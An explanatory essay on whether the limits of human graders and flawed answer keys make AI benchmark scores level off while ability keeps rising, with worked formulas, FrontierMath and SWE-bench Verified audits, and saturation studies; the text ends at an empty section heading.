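# Do the limits of human graders hide superhuman AI progress and make forecasts late?

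## What is the argument that graders hide AI progress?

Most public claims about AI progress rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers give the same tasks to one model after another, plot the scores by release date, and use the curve to estimate the speed of progress. The grader that scores each answer may be a human expert, an answer key written by experts, a test program that runs submitted code, or another AI model. People disagree about what happens to the curve once the systems are as good as the graders. One side holds that scores then level off while ability keeps growing, so anyone who extends the curve will predict that new abilities arrive later than they do. The other side replies that when nobody can check an apparent gain, it is often not real.

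*Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure as collecting a dataset of questions, producing an answer key, and grading against that key. People normally write both the questions and the reference answers, and the procedure assumes that the reference answers are right. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023, is typical. In *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a podcast from the research group Epoch AI, a speaker recalls that several experts reviewed each question and also tried the questions from other fields, to make sure that the chemistry was hard for physicists. Humanity's Last Exam, introduced in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026, *Nature* version), was designed to be harder, with questions at the frontier of human knowledge, because models were already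 scoring above 90% on older tests.

A test score is weaker evidence of ability for a machine than for a person. Writers at the University of Sydney (2026) illustrate this with the bar exam. A student who passes will probably make a competent lawyer, because the examiners designed the test for people, and in people the knowledge it samples carries over to the job. A model that passes has shown only that it can produce correct-looking answers to legal questions. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), researchers mostly ignore the gap between score and ability, and report a result on a mathematics benchmark as if it were mathematical ability.

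*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) describes the gap between a system's score s and its true quality q with the equation s = q + ξ + ε/B. Here ξ is systematic error, such as the boost from having seen the questions in training, ε is random noise, and B is the power of the questions to separate the leading models. As the questions get too easy, B falls and the noise term grows. The "ceiling" in the title refers to running out of hard questions. A grader who cannot follow the best systems would instead appear as a negative ξ that gets larger in magnitude as q rises.

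### Ceilings, finished tests and bored users

A grader ceiling is the level of ability above which a grader misses some or all further improvement. For example, if a radiologist grades a program's readings of scans against her own, she will mark the program wrong on any scans that it reads correctly and she misreads.

This problem differs from AI reaching the maximum score on a test. *What AI scores while we can still keep score* reports that AI systems earned 42 out of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2026, under the same official grading as the human contestants. The judges could tell that the solutions were right and had no more points to award. Harder problems fix that, but they don't help if the radiologist also has to supply the answers.

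Both situations can end in saturation, where a benchmark's best scores are too close together to tell the leading models apart. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured saturation on 60 language-model benchmarks by comparing the gap between the first and fifth highest scores with the gap that chance could produce on a test of that size. Nearly half the benchmarks showed saturation by this measure. Reaching human level did not count as saturation, since two models can both beat people and still differ clearly from each other. The researchers would prefer to call a benchmark "saturated" only if its top scores are also close to the highest attainable, and "stagnated" otherwise, but they concede that the two are hard to separate in practice. They use the best score so far as a stand-in for the highest attainable score, so their index can show that scores have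 levelled off, but not whether the test, the grader or the models are the reason.

Progress can also go unnoticed because the public doesn't follow the benchmarks that measure it. In *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*, an essay for TIME, Garrison Lovely (2025) noted that newspapers were reporting a slowdown in the same weeks that OpenAI announced its o3 model. The best model of June 2023 had barely beaten chance on the hardest graduate-level science questions. OpenAI's o1 passed the human experts in September 2024, and o3 added about another ten points in December. On a benchmark of real software repairs, the top score rose from 4.4% to about 72% in a year. Lovely argued that most people saw none of this because they do not do graduate-level science. His claim is weaker than the one about graders, since the benchmarks he cites did measure the progress. In the companion post *Is AI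 Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?*, he had also cited a paper claiming that materials scientists discovered 44% more materials with AI help. MIT later disowned that paper and TIME removed the reference, but the benchmark figures do not depend on it.

In *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good*, Sean Goedecke suspects that people who chat with AI models see fast improvement up to their own level and then an apparent plateau. He compares this to chess, where he is a weak player who would lose to programs from the early 1980s. Judging only by his own games, he would conclude that chess programs improved quickly until they beat him every time and then stopped, although their ratings have roughly doubled since. Goedecke could solve this problem by asking a better player, but the argument about graders concerns cases where there is no better judge to ask.

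### Grandmasters as graders

In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, David Manheim asks the reader to imagine trying to measure progress in computer chess in 1970. The program Mac Hack VI plays decently and wins some tournaments, but is no match for a grandmaster. A sensible way to measure progress would be to have grandmasters choose the best move in each of a set of positions, then count how often a program finds that move or at least avoids a blunder.

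The plan would work for decades. While the programs are clearly weaker, nearly every disagreement between program and grandmaster is the program's mistake, so better programs get better marks and the ranking comes out about right. By the late 1990s it would start to fail, because the grandmaster's move is no longer always the move that wins. Another decade on, every serious program is stronger than every human, and most disagreements are now the grandmaster's mistake. A program that improves further gains nothing by it, and may lose marks for moves that are too good. This is false rejection, the grader's error of failing a good answer. (The opposite error, passing a bad answer, is false acceptance.)

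Manheim himself says that nobody used human graders to measure progress in chess. Programs play one another, and the results rank them without anyone judging the moves. Even a grandmaster who lost to a program could not necessarily tell whether it was slightly or overwhelmingly stronger. Manheim worries about the many fields where AI systems cannot compete directly like this.

His main example is medicine. If a program reports cancer on a scan where no doctor can see any, this counts as an error when graded against the doctors' labels. If the patient falls ill a year later, the program was right, but somebody has to go back and check, which he thinks is unlikely. The problem is worse for treatment, because doctors will reject a prescription they consider wrong, and then nobody finds out whether it would have worked. He also mentions self-driving cars, where the outcome can be measured and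 they have fewer accidents. But because they must keep to the speed limit, nobody learns whether they could drive much faster and still be safer than people.

Manheim uses "superhuman" for systems far better than the top humans, while the more common threshold is being better than the best human experts at the task. He does not claim that graders hide progress in every field. Mathematical proofs can be checked, and he expects people to notice when machines prove what humans cannot. When measurement fails, developers can still make better models without knowing how good they are.

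### The argument in four premises

Manheim's essay is about measurement and leaves forecasting alone. With the step to forecasts added, the argument looks like this:

1. Benchmark scores rest on graders of expert level, who either judge the answers or wrote the answer key.
2. Such graders cannot register ability above their own.
3. The leading AI systems are at or near that level.
4. Forecasters extend the curves that these scores form.

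If all four hold, forecasts are late: the ability in question arrives before the forecast date.

Some benchmarks depend on experts more than others. GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam use answer keys written by experts. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) reports that the official judges at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad marked AI solutions by the criteria they use for students. The same article lists benchmarks that don't rely on expert graders. One consists of math problems that people have tried and failed to solve, chosen so that a program can evaluate a proposed solution. Another measures how much a model can speed up a piece of numerical software. Even when experts wrote the answer key, relying on them hides progress only if the key is wrong or incomplete where a better system would be right, and the way to find out is to audit existing benchmarks.

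The argument depends mostly on the claim that graders cannot recognize ability above their own. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) starts from the observation that humans would be poor substitutes for ground truth when evaluating a superhuman model, and an article in ACM Queue compares the grader to a student marking the teacher's solution. The claim is too strong as a general statement, because people can grade solvers much better than themselves on problems whose answers they already know. A commenter on *What AI scores while we can still keep score* noted that it can be easy to construct a problem whose answer the setter knows and can prove, but which is still very hard to solve.

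Graders can also look for mistakes without knowing the correct answer. Fluri and his co-authors found that a chess engine gave opposite valuations to equivalent boards, without needing to know which valuation was right. Marro and colleagues built a procedure on this idea. One model answers a question, a rival model has to point to a specific error, and a judge rules only on that alleged error, which is far easier than certifying a long proof. When they tested eight models on mathematics this way, the resulting ranking correlated with ordinary benchmarks, and it held up when weaker models replaced people as judges. They note that an answer that survives has not been shown to be correct. The procedure also works only in fields where errors are short and checkable, which rules out a good part of medicine.

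The most direct evidence on weak graders is newer and mixed. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used questions that the three best models of the previous half-year had all answered correctly, so scores on them no longer separated the leaders. An AI judge compared pairs of correct solutions, and the researchers used its comparisons to predict how well newer models would do on harder questions. The prediction error was 5.3 times smaller than with the scores alone, so the judge could still detect differences in ability that the scores no longer showed. But judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models, which appeared in early 2025 and write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. A grader ceiling could explain this, but so could judges being confused by an unfamiliar style of solution, which is closer to the researchers' own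 explanation.

Whether the leading systems have reached expert level depends on the field and on what "expert level" means. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* notes that "superhuman" in this literature often means better than the average person who sat the test, which is far below the best expert. The premise that systems have reached expert level now looks safe for text questions that experts can answer in a few hours, because Epoch AI declared that kind of benchmark obsolete in a May 2026 article. But the same article reports that top models scored around 40% at matching the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture to the steps in its manual, which people seem to manage in under half an hour.

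Forecasters do extend benchmark curves, and *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* criticizes this habit. Most benchmarks are loose collections of tasks, it argues, so ten points at one end of the scale may represent far more progress than ten points at the other. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* adds that scores cannot go above 100%, so a slowdown near that limit doesn't prove that AI has hit a wall. Both posts also give reason to doubt confident claims that forecasts are late, because a scale that understates progress in one range can overstate it in another.

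Single benchmarks saturate quickly, so some forecasters combine them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), for example, combines many into one long scale. This deals with tests that have run out of hard questions. But if experts of the same level graded all the tests, the combined scale would still be limited by what those experts can judge. Checking whether this limit has made forecasts late requires comparing dated predictions with what happened afterwards.

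### Two other readings of a flat curve

Perhaps the curve is flat because progress has slowed. Cal Newport made this case in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. He argues that GPT-3 and GPT-4 improved so much because of pretraining, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text, and because companies made both the model and the text larger. Some time after GPT-4, scaling up this way began to yield smaller gains. Companies turned to post-training, which refines a pretrained model for particular kinds of task. This improved scores on specific benchmarks without the earlier jumps in usefulness. Newport quotes the AI critic Gary Marcus, who had not heard many companies say that the models of 2025 were much more useful to them than those of 2024. On this account, there is no hidden ability, and forecasters are right to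 take the flat curve at face value.

The apparent gain beyond the experts may also not be real. When a system contradicts an expert, the ordinary explanation is that the system is wrong. In chess, game results showed that the machine was right; without them, calling its odd moves superhuman would have been a guess. Graders at the edge of their competence also accept bad work. A journal editor who commented under Newport's essay wrote that AI-generated submissions in the editor's own areas soon prove to be rubbish, while those from outside often look good at a glance. Test scores can overstate ability too. Esposito and Zhang list test questions that leak into training data among the causes of inflated results, and Goedecke, though sympathetic to the idea of an invisible plateau, thinks that companies train on material close enough to the tests to get strong results. If the gain isn't real,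 the expert-graded curve may already be too high, and forecasts that extend it would predict progress too early.

All of these readings are consistent with the same flat line, but other checks could tell them apart. If graders are holding the scores down, then a measure that needs no expert opinion, such as games won or proofs verified by a computer, should keep climbing after the expert-graded score has stopped. If progress has slowed, the two should flatten at about the same time. If the gains are unreal, someone who checks the answers properly should find many mistakes.

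## How can a score stop rising while ability keeps rising?

Mistakes in an answer key limit how high a solver can score by answering correctly. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and the experts who wrote the key got 80 of them wrong. A solver that answers every question correctly will match the key 920 times and score 92%. It could score higher only by giving some of the same wrong answers as the experts.

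More generally, let e be the share of wrong keys and a the solver's true accuracy, the same on all questions. Then

score = a(1 − e) + e × m

where m is how often the solver happens to give the key's wrong answer on the wrongly keyed questions. These lucky matches don't add much. If the questions have four options and the solver's mistakes fall evenly on the three wrong ones, a third of its mistakes on the wrongly keyed questions will match the key. With e = 8% and a true accuracy of 70%, the score comes to about 65%, and less than one point of that is luck. Ten points of real improvement show up as about nine, until the curve stops at 92%.

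The score can even fall as ability rises if the solver starts out making the same mistakes as the experts. A solver that learned from the same textbooks might make all 80 of them, and would then score 100% with a true accuracy of 92%. From there, each percentage point of accuracy it gains lowers its score by one point. Once it has corrected 50 of the 80 mistakes, it is 97% accurate but scores 95%. When it has corrected them all, it is 100% accurate but scores 92%.

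Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) proved in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* that a model's score against human labels never exceeds its true accuracy if, on the items that people labelled wrongly, the model gives the true label more often than any particular wrong one. The solver that copies the experts' mistakes doesn't meet this condition, so its score can be too high.

Some real models pick up the labellers' mistakes. For *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) had people correct the labels in well-known image collections, then rescored existing image classifiers. On the mislabelled images, larger models matched the wrong labels more often than smaller models did, and the corrected labels less often. There were too few such images to change the overall ranking of the models, but on one collection, a small model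 would have overtaken a larger one if the share of mislabelled images had risen by 6%. It isn't clear how far language models inherit the mistakes of the experts who write their tests, because the study tested only image classifiers and the training labels in at least one of the collections contain errors too.

Wrong answer keys distort scores most near the top of the scale. If 8% of the keys are wrong, a solver with 50% accuracy appears to miss about 54% of the questions, and the wrong keys account for only 4 of those 54 points. A solver with 98% accuracy appears to miss about 10%, and the wrong keys account for 8 of those 10 points. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) revised existing answer keys and found that the number of apparent model errors fell on most of the benchmarks, often by more than half.

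### Graders who choose between two answers

Pairwise comparison uses no answer key. The grader picks the better of two answers. On the website Chatbot Arena, for example, users vote between the answers of two AI models. According to *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), the site turns these votes into a ranking with variants of the Bradley-Terry model. This statistical model gives each AI model a strength, and the chance that one beats another depends only on the difference between their strengths.

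The Elo rating used in chess follows the same curve, and *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) describes it as a way to approximate the Bradley-Terry model from results as they come in. If one player's rating is D points above another's, the stronger player's expected win rate p, ignoring draws, is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

and so the gap that belongs to a given win rate is

D = 400 × log10(p / (1 − p)).

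Players with equal ratings each win half the time. A player rated 400 points higher wins about 91% of the time, and one rated about 511 points higher wins 95% of the time.

In chess, the board decides who won. A grader who compares answers can get it wrong. Let p now be the share of pairs in which the stronger model's answer really is better, and let r be the probability that the grader picks the better answer of a pair. The stronger model gets the vote if its answer is better and the grader notices, or if its answer is worse and the grader errs:

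measured win rate = rp + (1 − r)(1 − p)

*Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues, 2019) gives this formula as part of CrowdBT, a model that other researchers devised in 2013 for online workers whose reliability varies.

If a model gives the better answer in 95% of its pairs and the grader picks the better answer with probability r = 0.7, the measured win rate is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05, or 68%. The Elo gap shrinks from about 511 points to about 131. Even a model whose answers are always better gets only 70% of this grader's votes, so the measured gap can never exceed about 147 Elo points. Grading errors multiply the win rate's distance from 50% by 2r − 1, here 0.4, so 45 percentage points become 18. At r = 0.5 the multiplier is zero, and every pair of models looks equal.

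As long as r stays above one half and doesn't change, the ratings are squashed but still in the right order, and a better model still gets a higher rating. For the curve to level off, r has to fall as the models improve, which is what a grader ceiling would look like here. Suppose that each new model truly beats the one before it in 75% of pairs, a gap of 191 points, while the grader gets worse at telling them apart:

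| New model | Grader's r | Measured win rate over predecessor | Measured total gain (Elo) | True total gain (Elo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.0 | 75% | 191 | 191 |
| 2nd | 0.9 | 70% | 338 | 382 |
| 3rd | 0.8 | 65% | 446 | 573 |
| 4th | 0.7 | 60% | 516 | 763 |
| 5th | 0.6 | 55% | 551 | 954 |
| 6th | 0.5 | 50% | 551 | 1,145 |

The measured ratings level off at less than half the true gain, even though every model improved by the same amount. The ratings alone would not reveal this shortfall. Methods of this kind typically assume that all raters are equally reliable, as *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* notes, so they don't estimate r.

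More graders can help. If each has r = 0.7 and they err independently, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of eleven 92%. But if the graders all miss the same thing, the majority will be wrong however many there are. A grader who sees no difference between two answers may also choose by something irrelevant, such as an answer's position on the screen. Bugakova and colleagues studied workers who do this. CrowdBT can only treat such workers as random, with r near one half, and gets no information from their votes.

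r can also fall below one half if the grader tends to prefer the worse answer, as a grandmaster who distrusts strange-looking moves might. With r = 0.4, the model that truly wins 95% of its pairs gets only 41% of the votes and is ranked below the model it beats.

### Questions that are too easy

Even a perfect grader can't separate two models that both answer everything correctly. Test designers describe this with item difficulty, which puts questions and solvers on one scale: a solver whose ability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance of getting it right. In the simplest version, the chance of a correct answer follows the same S-shaped curve as the Bradley-Terry model, with the question in the role of the opponent:

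chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718.

If two models differ in ability by one unit, then on a question halfway between them, the better model succeeds 62% of the time and the other 38%. On a question four units easier, they succeed 98.9% and 97.1% of the time. The same difference in ability produces a gap of 24 points on the first question and less than two on the second. For the gap to be twice its standard error, a tester would need about 30 questions of the harder kind, or about 470 of the easier kind. Questions four units harder than the halfway point distinguish the models just as poorly as the easy ones, because both models almost always fail.

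Esposito and Zhang build this into their model of benchmark scores through the term B, the benchmark's power to separate the leading models. They calculate B by adding up the discriminating power d of all the questions, each weighted by its importance:

d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here θ is the difficulty of the question, c is the ability of the leading models, and z runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the question has leaked or developers have tuned their models to it. φ can have any shape that peaks when θ equals c and falls on both sides. As c rises, the easy questions stop contributing one after another, and the benchmark's remaining power comes from questions with difficulty close to c. A question with z = 0.5 counts half as much as it would with z = 0.

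They did not fit this model to any benchmark's scores. Their data come from micro1, which supplies professionals for AI training and evaluation, and cover the pay of more than a thousand of them. Those who did the hardest quarter of tasks earned a premium about 28 percentage points higher than those who did the easiest quarter. This supports the claim that people who can write hard questions are scarce. It doesn't show how quickly benchmarks become less useful, and micro1 has an obvious interest in people believing that expert labour is valuable.

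Easy questions can be replaced with harder ones, but Esposito and Zhang expect these to become ever more expensive. They also observe that experts may disagree about the right answers to hard questions, so the replacements can bring errors back into the answer key. Harder questions may therefore remove the cap on scores that comes from easy questions while lowering the cap that comes from errors in the key.

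### What a pass can prove

A grader who reads only the last line of a solution will give the same mark to a sound argument and a lucky guess that end in the same number. In general, graders cannot give different marks to answers they cannot tell apart. A solver that passes is therefore good enough for this grader, and may be much better.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves a version of this. It describes a grader by how it sorts inputs into groups whose members look identical to it. The solver also sorts inputs into groups, possibly different ones. In the paper's main test, the grader sends the solver an input and accepts any reply it can't tell apart from that input. A solver that confuses two inputs the grader can distinguish has to give the same reply to both, so it fails on at least one. A solver that passes on every input must therefore draw all the distinctions the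 grader draws. It may draw more, but that doesn't change its result. No other test this grader can mark would establish more about which distinctions the solver draws.

One example in the paper uses twenty worked solutions, in which each final answer from 0 to 9 appears once with valid reasoning and once with flawed reasoning. The judge reads only the final answer, so it can sort the solutions into only ten groups. It fails a solver that misreads 8 as 3, but it passes both a solver that follows the reasoning and one that ignores it. With a second judge who reads only the reasoning, the two judges together can tell all twenty solutions apart, and the solver that ignores the reasoning fails. A second judge who also read only the final answer would not have separated any more solutions.

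The proof needs strong assumptions:

- The solver has no memory of earlier questions and always gives the same reply to the same input.
- Two inputs either look identical or they don't, with nothing in between.
- Every one of the grader's groups contains at least one reply that the solver could give.
- The grader tries every input.

Mahran concedes that nobody can try every input in practice. Random replies weaken the floor but don't remove it. A solver that can't tell two inputs apart has at most a one in four chance of passing on both by luck, and repeating each input five times cuts this to about one in a thousand.

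The floor also concerns only whether a solver can tell questions apart. A program that copies its input back passes the test without understanding anything. The floor bears on competence only in that, if two questions need different answers and a solver can't tell them apart, it will get at least one wrong.

This result is nearly true by definition, and it doesn't help estimate how far above the floor a particular model is. But it does imply that benchmark designers can raise the floor by using a judge who notices more, and not by giving the same judge harder questions to mark.

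It also explains why graders make errors. Suppose two scans look the same to a radiologist, but one is from a patient with cancer and the other is from a healthy patient. If the report on each scan says "cancer", she has to give both reports the same grade, so she will either pass a false alarm or fail a correct diagnosis. If she must choose between two reports that look equally good to her, she can only guess, so r is one half.

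### Checking an answer and producing one

None of this requires the grader to be as able as the solver. The grader only has to tell right answers from wrong ones, which is often easier than finding a right one. For example, it takes a while to find by hand two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, but a child who couldn't have found them can check in a minute that 83 × 97 = 8,051.

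Computer scientists use the name NP for problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. Most believe that some of these problems take far longer to solve than to check, though nobody has proved it. For such problems, a grader can be much weaker than the solver and still be right every time. The principle about verdicts still holds, but it does no harm here, because the only difference that matters is whether a solution is correct, and the grader can see that.

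How much easier it is to check an answer than to find one depends on what the answer claims. Given a route through fifty cities, anyone can confirm that it is shorter than 5,000 kilometres by adding up the distances, but there may be no such simple way to check a claim that no shorter route exists. In chess, anyone who knows the rules can confirm a checkmate, but confirming that a quiet move is the best one takes about as much skill as finding it. This is why the grandmasters in Manheim's thought experiment fail as judges of moves, although a beginner could have recorded who won each game. Judging a medical treatment is closer to judging a quiet move than to confirming a checkmate.

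A weak grader can also get help from other systems. Mahran points to a 2018 proposal by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, in which two AI systems debate each other in front of a judge. In theory, debate lets a judge who could otherwise decide only NP problems decide those in PSPACE, a class that computer scientists believe to be much larger. This assumes that both systems argue perfectly, so it does not show what any existing judge can do. Mahran's floor result does not cover debate, because it involves only one solver facing the grader.

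Even imperfect labels can sometimes show that a model is more accurate than the people who wrote them. Xu and colleagues use how often labellers agree with each other to set an upper limit on their average accuracy. If two people are each right on 90% of items and their errors are independent, both are right on 81%, so they agree on at least 81%. Therefore, if a large group of labellers agree with each other on only 81% of items on average, their average accuracy can't be above 90%. If a model agrees with the labellers' majority vote on 93% of items, then under the condition described earlier, its true accuracy is at least 93%, which is higher than the average labeller's.

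The researchers applied this method to two language tasks, judging whether a text is positive or negative and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They found that some models had already passed the average labeller, which is a lower standard than passing the best human expert. The method also assumes that a labeller is at least as likely to be right when another labeller is right, and the method can fail for a model that has learned the labellers' mistakes.

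### The same errors can raise a score

A grader who sometimes fails good answers usually passes some bad ones as well, and the two errors pull the score in opposite directions. With a true accuracy of a,

score = a × (1 − false rejection rate) + (1 − a) × false acceptance rate

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) analysed a judge that rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones. With this judge, a model with a true accuracy of 20% scores 42% and one with a true accuracy of 95% scores 87%, so a real gain of 75 points looks like 45. The score is too high when true accuracy is below 75% and too low when it is above. Lee and colleagues wrote about AI judges and treated human judgement as the truth, but the same arithmetic applies to human graders who make mistakes.

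*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the same formula applies to win rates. If both error rates equal 1 − r, it becomes the pairwise comparison formula, and measured win rates can only move towards 50%. If the judge favours one side, measured win rates can also be too high. For example, in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), a small AI model acting as judge gave Claude 4 Opus a higher win rate than human raters did.

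Anyone who knows the two error rates can recover the true score. For the judge above, a score of 87% gives (0.87 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 95%. But to measure the error rates, Lee and colleagues need a sample of answers that somebody has already graded accurately. Nobody can supply that sample where models have overtaken the experts and no independent check exists.

The grader's error rates can also change from one model to the next. Suppose an old and a new model are both right half the time, but the new model's wrong answers sound more convincing. If the grader rejects 10% of correct answers from both models, but accepts 60% of the new model's wrong answers compared with 30% of the old model's, the score rises from 60% to 75%.

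## Are graders and answer keys already holding scores down?

In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, and the leading models' scores rose. FrontierMath consists of several hundred unpublished problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research mathematics. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), a model can reason and run code within its budget before submitting a short program that returns its answer. It gets one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. The reasoning earns no credit, so the score's accuracy depends on the problem statements and answer key being correct.

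The mathematicians had checked their work, and a second review of a random sample found errors in about 1 in 20 problems, which Epoch AI compared to the error rate in ImageNet, a well-known image collection. Epoch AI then used AI models to help review the problems, and reported in a May 2026 notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that this review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. By the time of the corrected release, announced in *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the figure was 42%, as Epoch AI had corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12 more. If the two reviews were looking for the same kind of error, the mathematicians working without AI had missed about seven out of eight flawed problems.

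### One model on both versions

Epoch AI reported that scores rose "across the board" while the ranking of models stayed similar. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro shows the size of the increase because it has scores on both the old and corrected versions of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the old scores, and The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), a newsletter that collects benchmark results, gives the corrected ones.

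| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems corrected or removed | 128 of 300 (43%) | 19 of 50 (38%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, old version | 50% | 38% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, corrected version | 82% | 59% |
| Old score expected if every faulty problem counted as a miss | 47% | 36% |
| Old score expected for a perfect solver | 57% | 62% |

The last two rows use the formula for wrong answer keys, score = a(1 − e) + e × m, where a is the true accuracy, e is the share of faulty problems, and m is the chance of scoring on a faulty problem. With the corrected score standing in for a, and m set to zero, the formula predicts old scores of 47% and 36%, close to the model's actual 50% and 38%. The jump is therefore about as large as it would be if nearly every fault made a correct answer count as wrong. On the old Tiers 1–3, a solver that never made a mistake would have scored about 57%, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored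 about seven points below that.

Removing problems explains little of the jump. If GPT-5.4 Pro had failed all five problems that Epoch AI removed from Tiers 1–3, dropping them would have raised its score by one point. On Tier 4, dropping seven failed problems would have raised its score by about six points, but the actual rise was 21. Chance matters more on Tier 4, where a score on 41 problems can easily be off by seven or eight points. The corrected scores also come from a newsletter, not from Epoch AI's own tables.

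A more serious worry is that the corrections favour AI models. If several models agreed on an answer and reviewers changed the key to match, a mistake the models shared would count as correct. Epoch AI planned a thorough human review before releasing new scores. This should catch most of these mistakes, because confirming a specific error is much easier than finding it.

Faults of this kind lower the strongest models' scores the most, because only models that solve a problem can be wrongly denied credit for it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes an earlier repair, in January 2026, to a problem where the grading program had been rejecting the right answer. GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 had solved it and received no credit.

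Benchmark errors can hide a difference between two good models. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the consultancy Digital Applied, reports that GPT-5.5 scored about 35% on the old Tier 4 and 72.5% on the corrected one. It was slightly behind GPT-5.4 Pro on the old version but leads it by 14 points on the corrected one. Tier 4 has so few problems that this lead could still be due to chance.

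Some errors may have pushed scores up. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. OpenAI also funded FrontierMath and has access to many of the solutions, so its models might have learned some of the answers. Epoch AI tested for this by comparing GPT-5.4 Pro's scores on problems Epoch had withheld from OpenAI with its scores on the rest. The model scored lower on the withheld problems in Tiers 1–3 (42% against 52%) and higher on those in Tier 4 (55% against 25%), but neither difference was statistically significant.

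On FrontierMath, answer keys written by experts have held scores down by a lot, because it is difficult to write hundreds of very hard problems without mistakes. This doesn't show that experts are unable to recognize ability above their own. A good graduate student would also have lost marks on the faulty problems, and the mathematicians could correct them once someone had pointed them out.

### Tests that reject working code

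Programming benchmarks usually use a test program instead of an answer key. In each of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks, a model receives a description of a fault in real software and changes the code, and a set of tests checks whether the repair works.

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. A programmer who does exactly what the task description asks can still fail if a test accepts only one way of writing the repair or checks for behaviour that is not in the description.

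According to the audit, at least 82 of the full set of 500 tasks are flawed. If no correct repair could pass them except by luck, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. But OpenAI also found that the leading models had seen some of the problems during training. A model that remembers the original repair can pass a test that rejects every other solution. Leaked solutions therefore offset some of the effect of the flawed tests, and a score above 84% would be a reason to suspect memorization. Akhtar and colleagues cite the audit as an example of a plateau caused by the evaluation rather than by the limits of the models.

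The 59.4% doesn't apply to the rest of the benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks where it expected problems. It also looked only at tasks that models tended to fail, so it was more likely to find false rejections than false acceptances, which would require inspecting the repairs that passed. OpenAI has an interest in blaming the tests for its models' failures, but anyone can check its argument about a particular test by reading the task and the code.

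Newer benchmarks have similar problems. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type, are faulty. If all of those tasks rejected correct repairs, a model could not honestly score much above 70%. If some of their tests are too lenient, they accept bad repairs and raise scores instead, and the 30% estimate alone doesn't separate the two kinds of fault.

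As with FrontierMath, the graders failed for ordinary reasons. Narrow tests rejected working repairs because their writers had thought of only one solution. A competent engineer can see that these repairs work, so better tests would remove this cap on scores even if the models were already better programmers than the engineers.

### How many benchmarks have gone flat

Most benchmarks have never had an audit as thorough as FrontierMath's, and all that outsiders can examine is the scores. Akhtar and colleagues counted 29 of their 60 benchmarks as highly or very highly saturated, 14 of them very highly. Their index is

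S = e^(−R²)

where R is the gap between the first and fifth best scores, divided by the standard error of that gap. S is 1 when the scores are identical and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. "High" saturation begins at 0.7, when the gap is less than about 0.6 standard errors.

These counts depend heavily on the formula for the standard error. A few of the benchmarks have hundreds of thousands of questions, which would make almost any gap between models look reliable. To dampen this effect, the index uses the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, so a test with 1,000 questions counts as if it had about 32. If the best model scores 90% on that test and the fifth best scores 86%, the index is 0.79, which is high saturation. With the ordinary standard error, the same gap is 2.8 standard errors wide and the index is practically zero.

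When the researchers tried the ordinary calculation, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order from most to least saturated, but only 18% stayed in the same category. The "nearly half" figure is therefore much less certain than it sounds, and many of these benchmarks may still separate their top models.

The study also doesn't show how many plateaus are caused by graders. Forty of the 60 benchmarks had documented quality problems, including wrong answers, ambiguous questions and leaked test data. These benchmarks were saturated more often, but they were also almost two years older on average, and older benchmarks tended to be more saturated. Tests that experts put together were less saturated than others of similar age. This is some evidence against expert graders being the main reason for flat scores, although experts may simply write harder questions.

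### Professionals as judges

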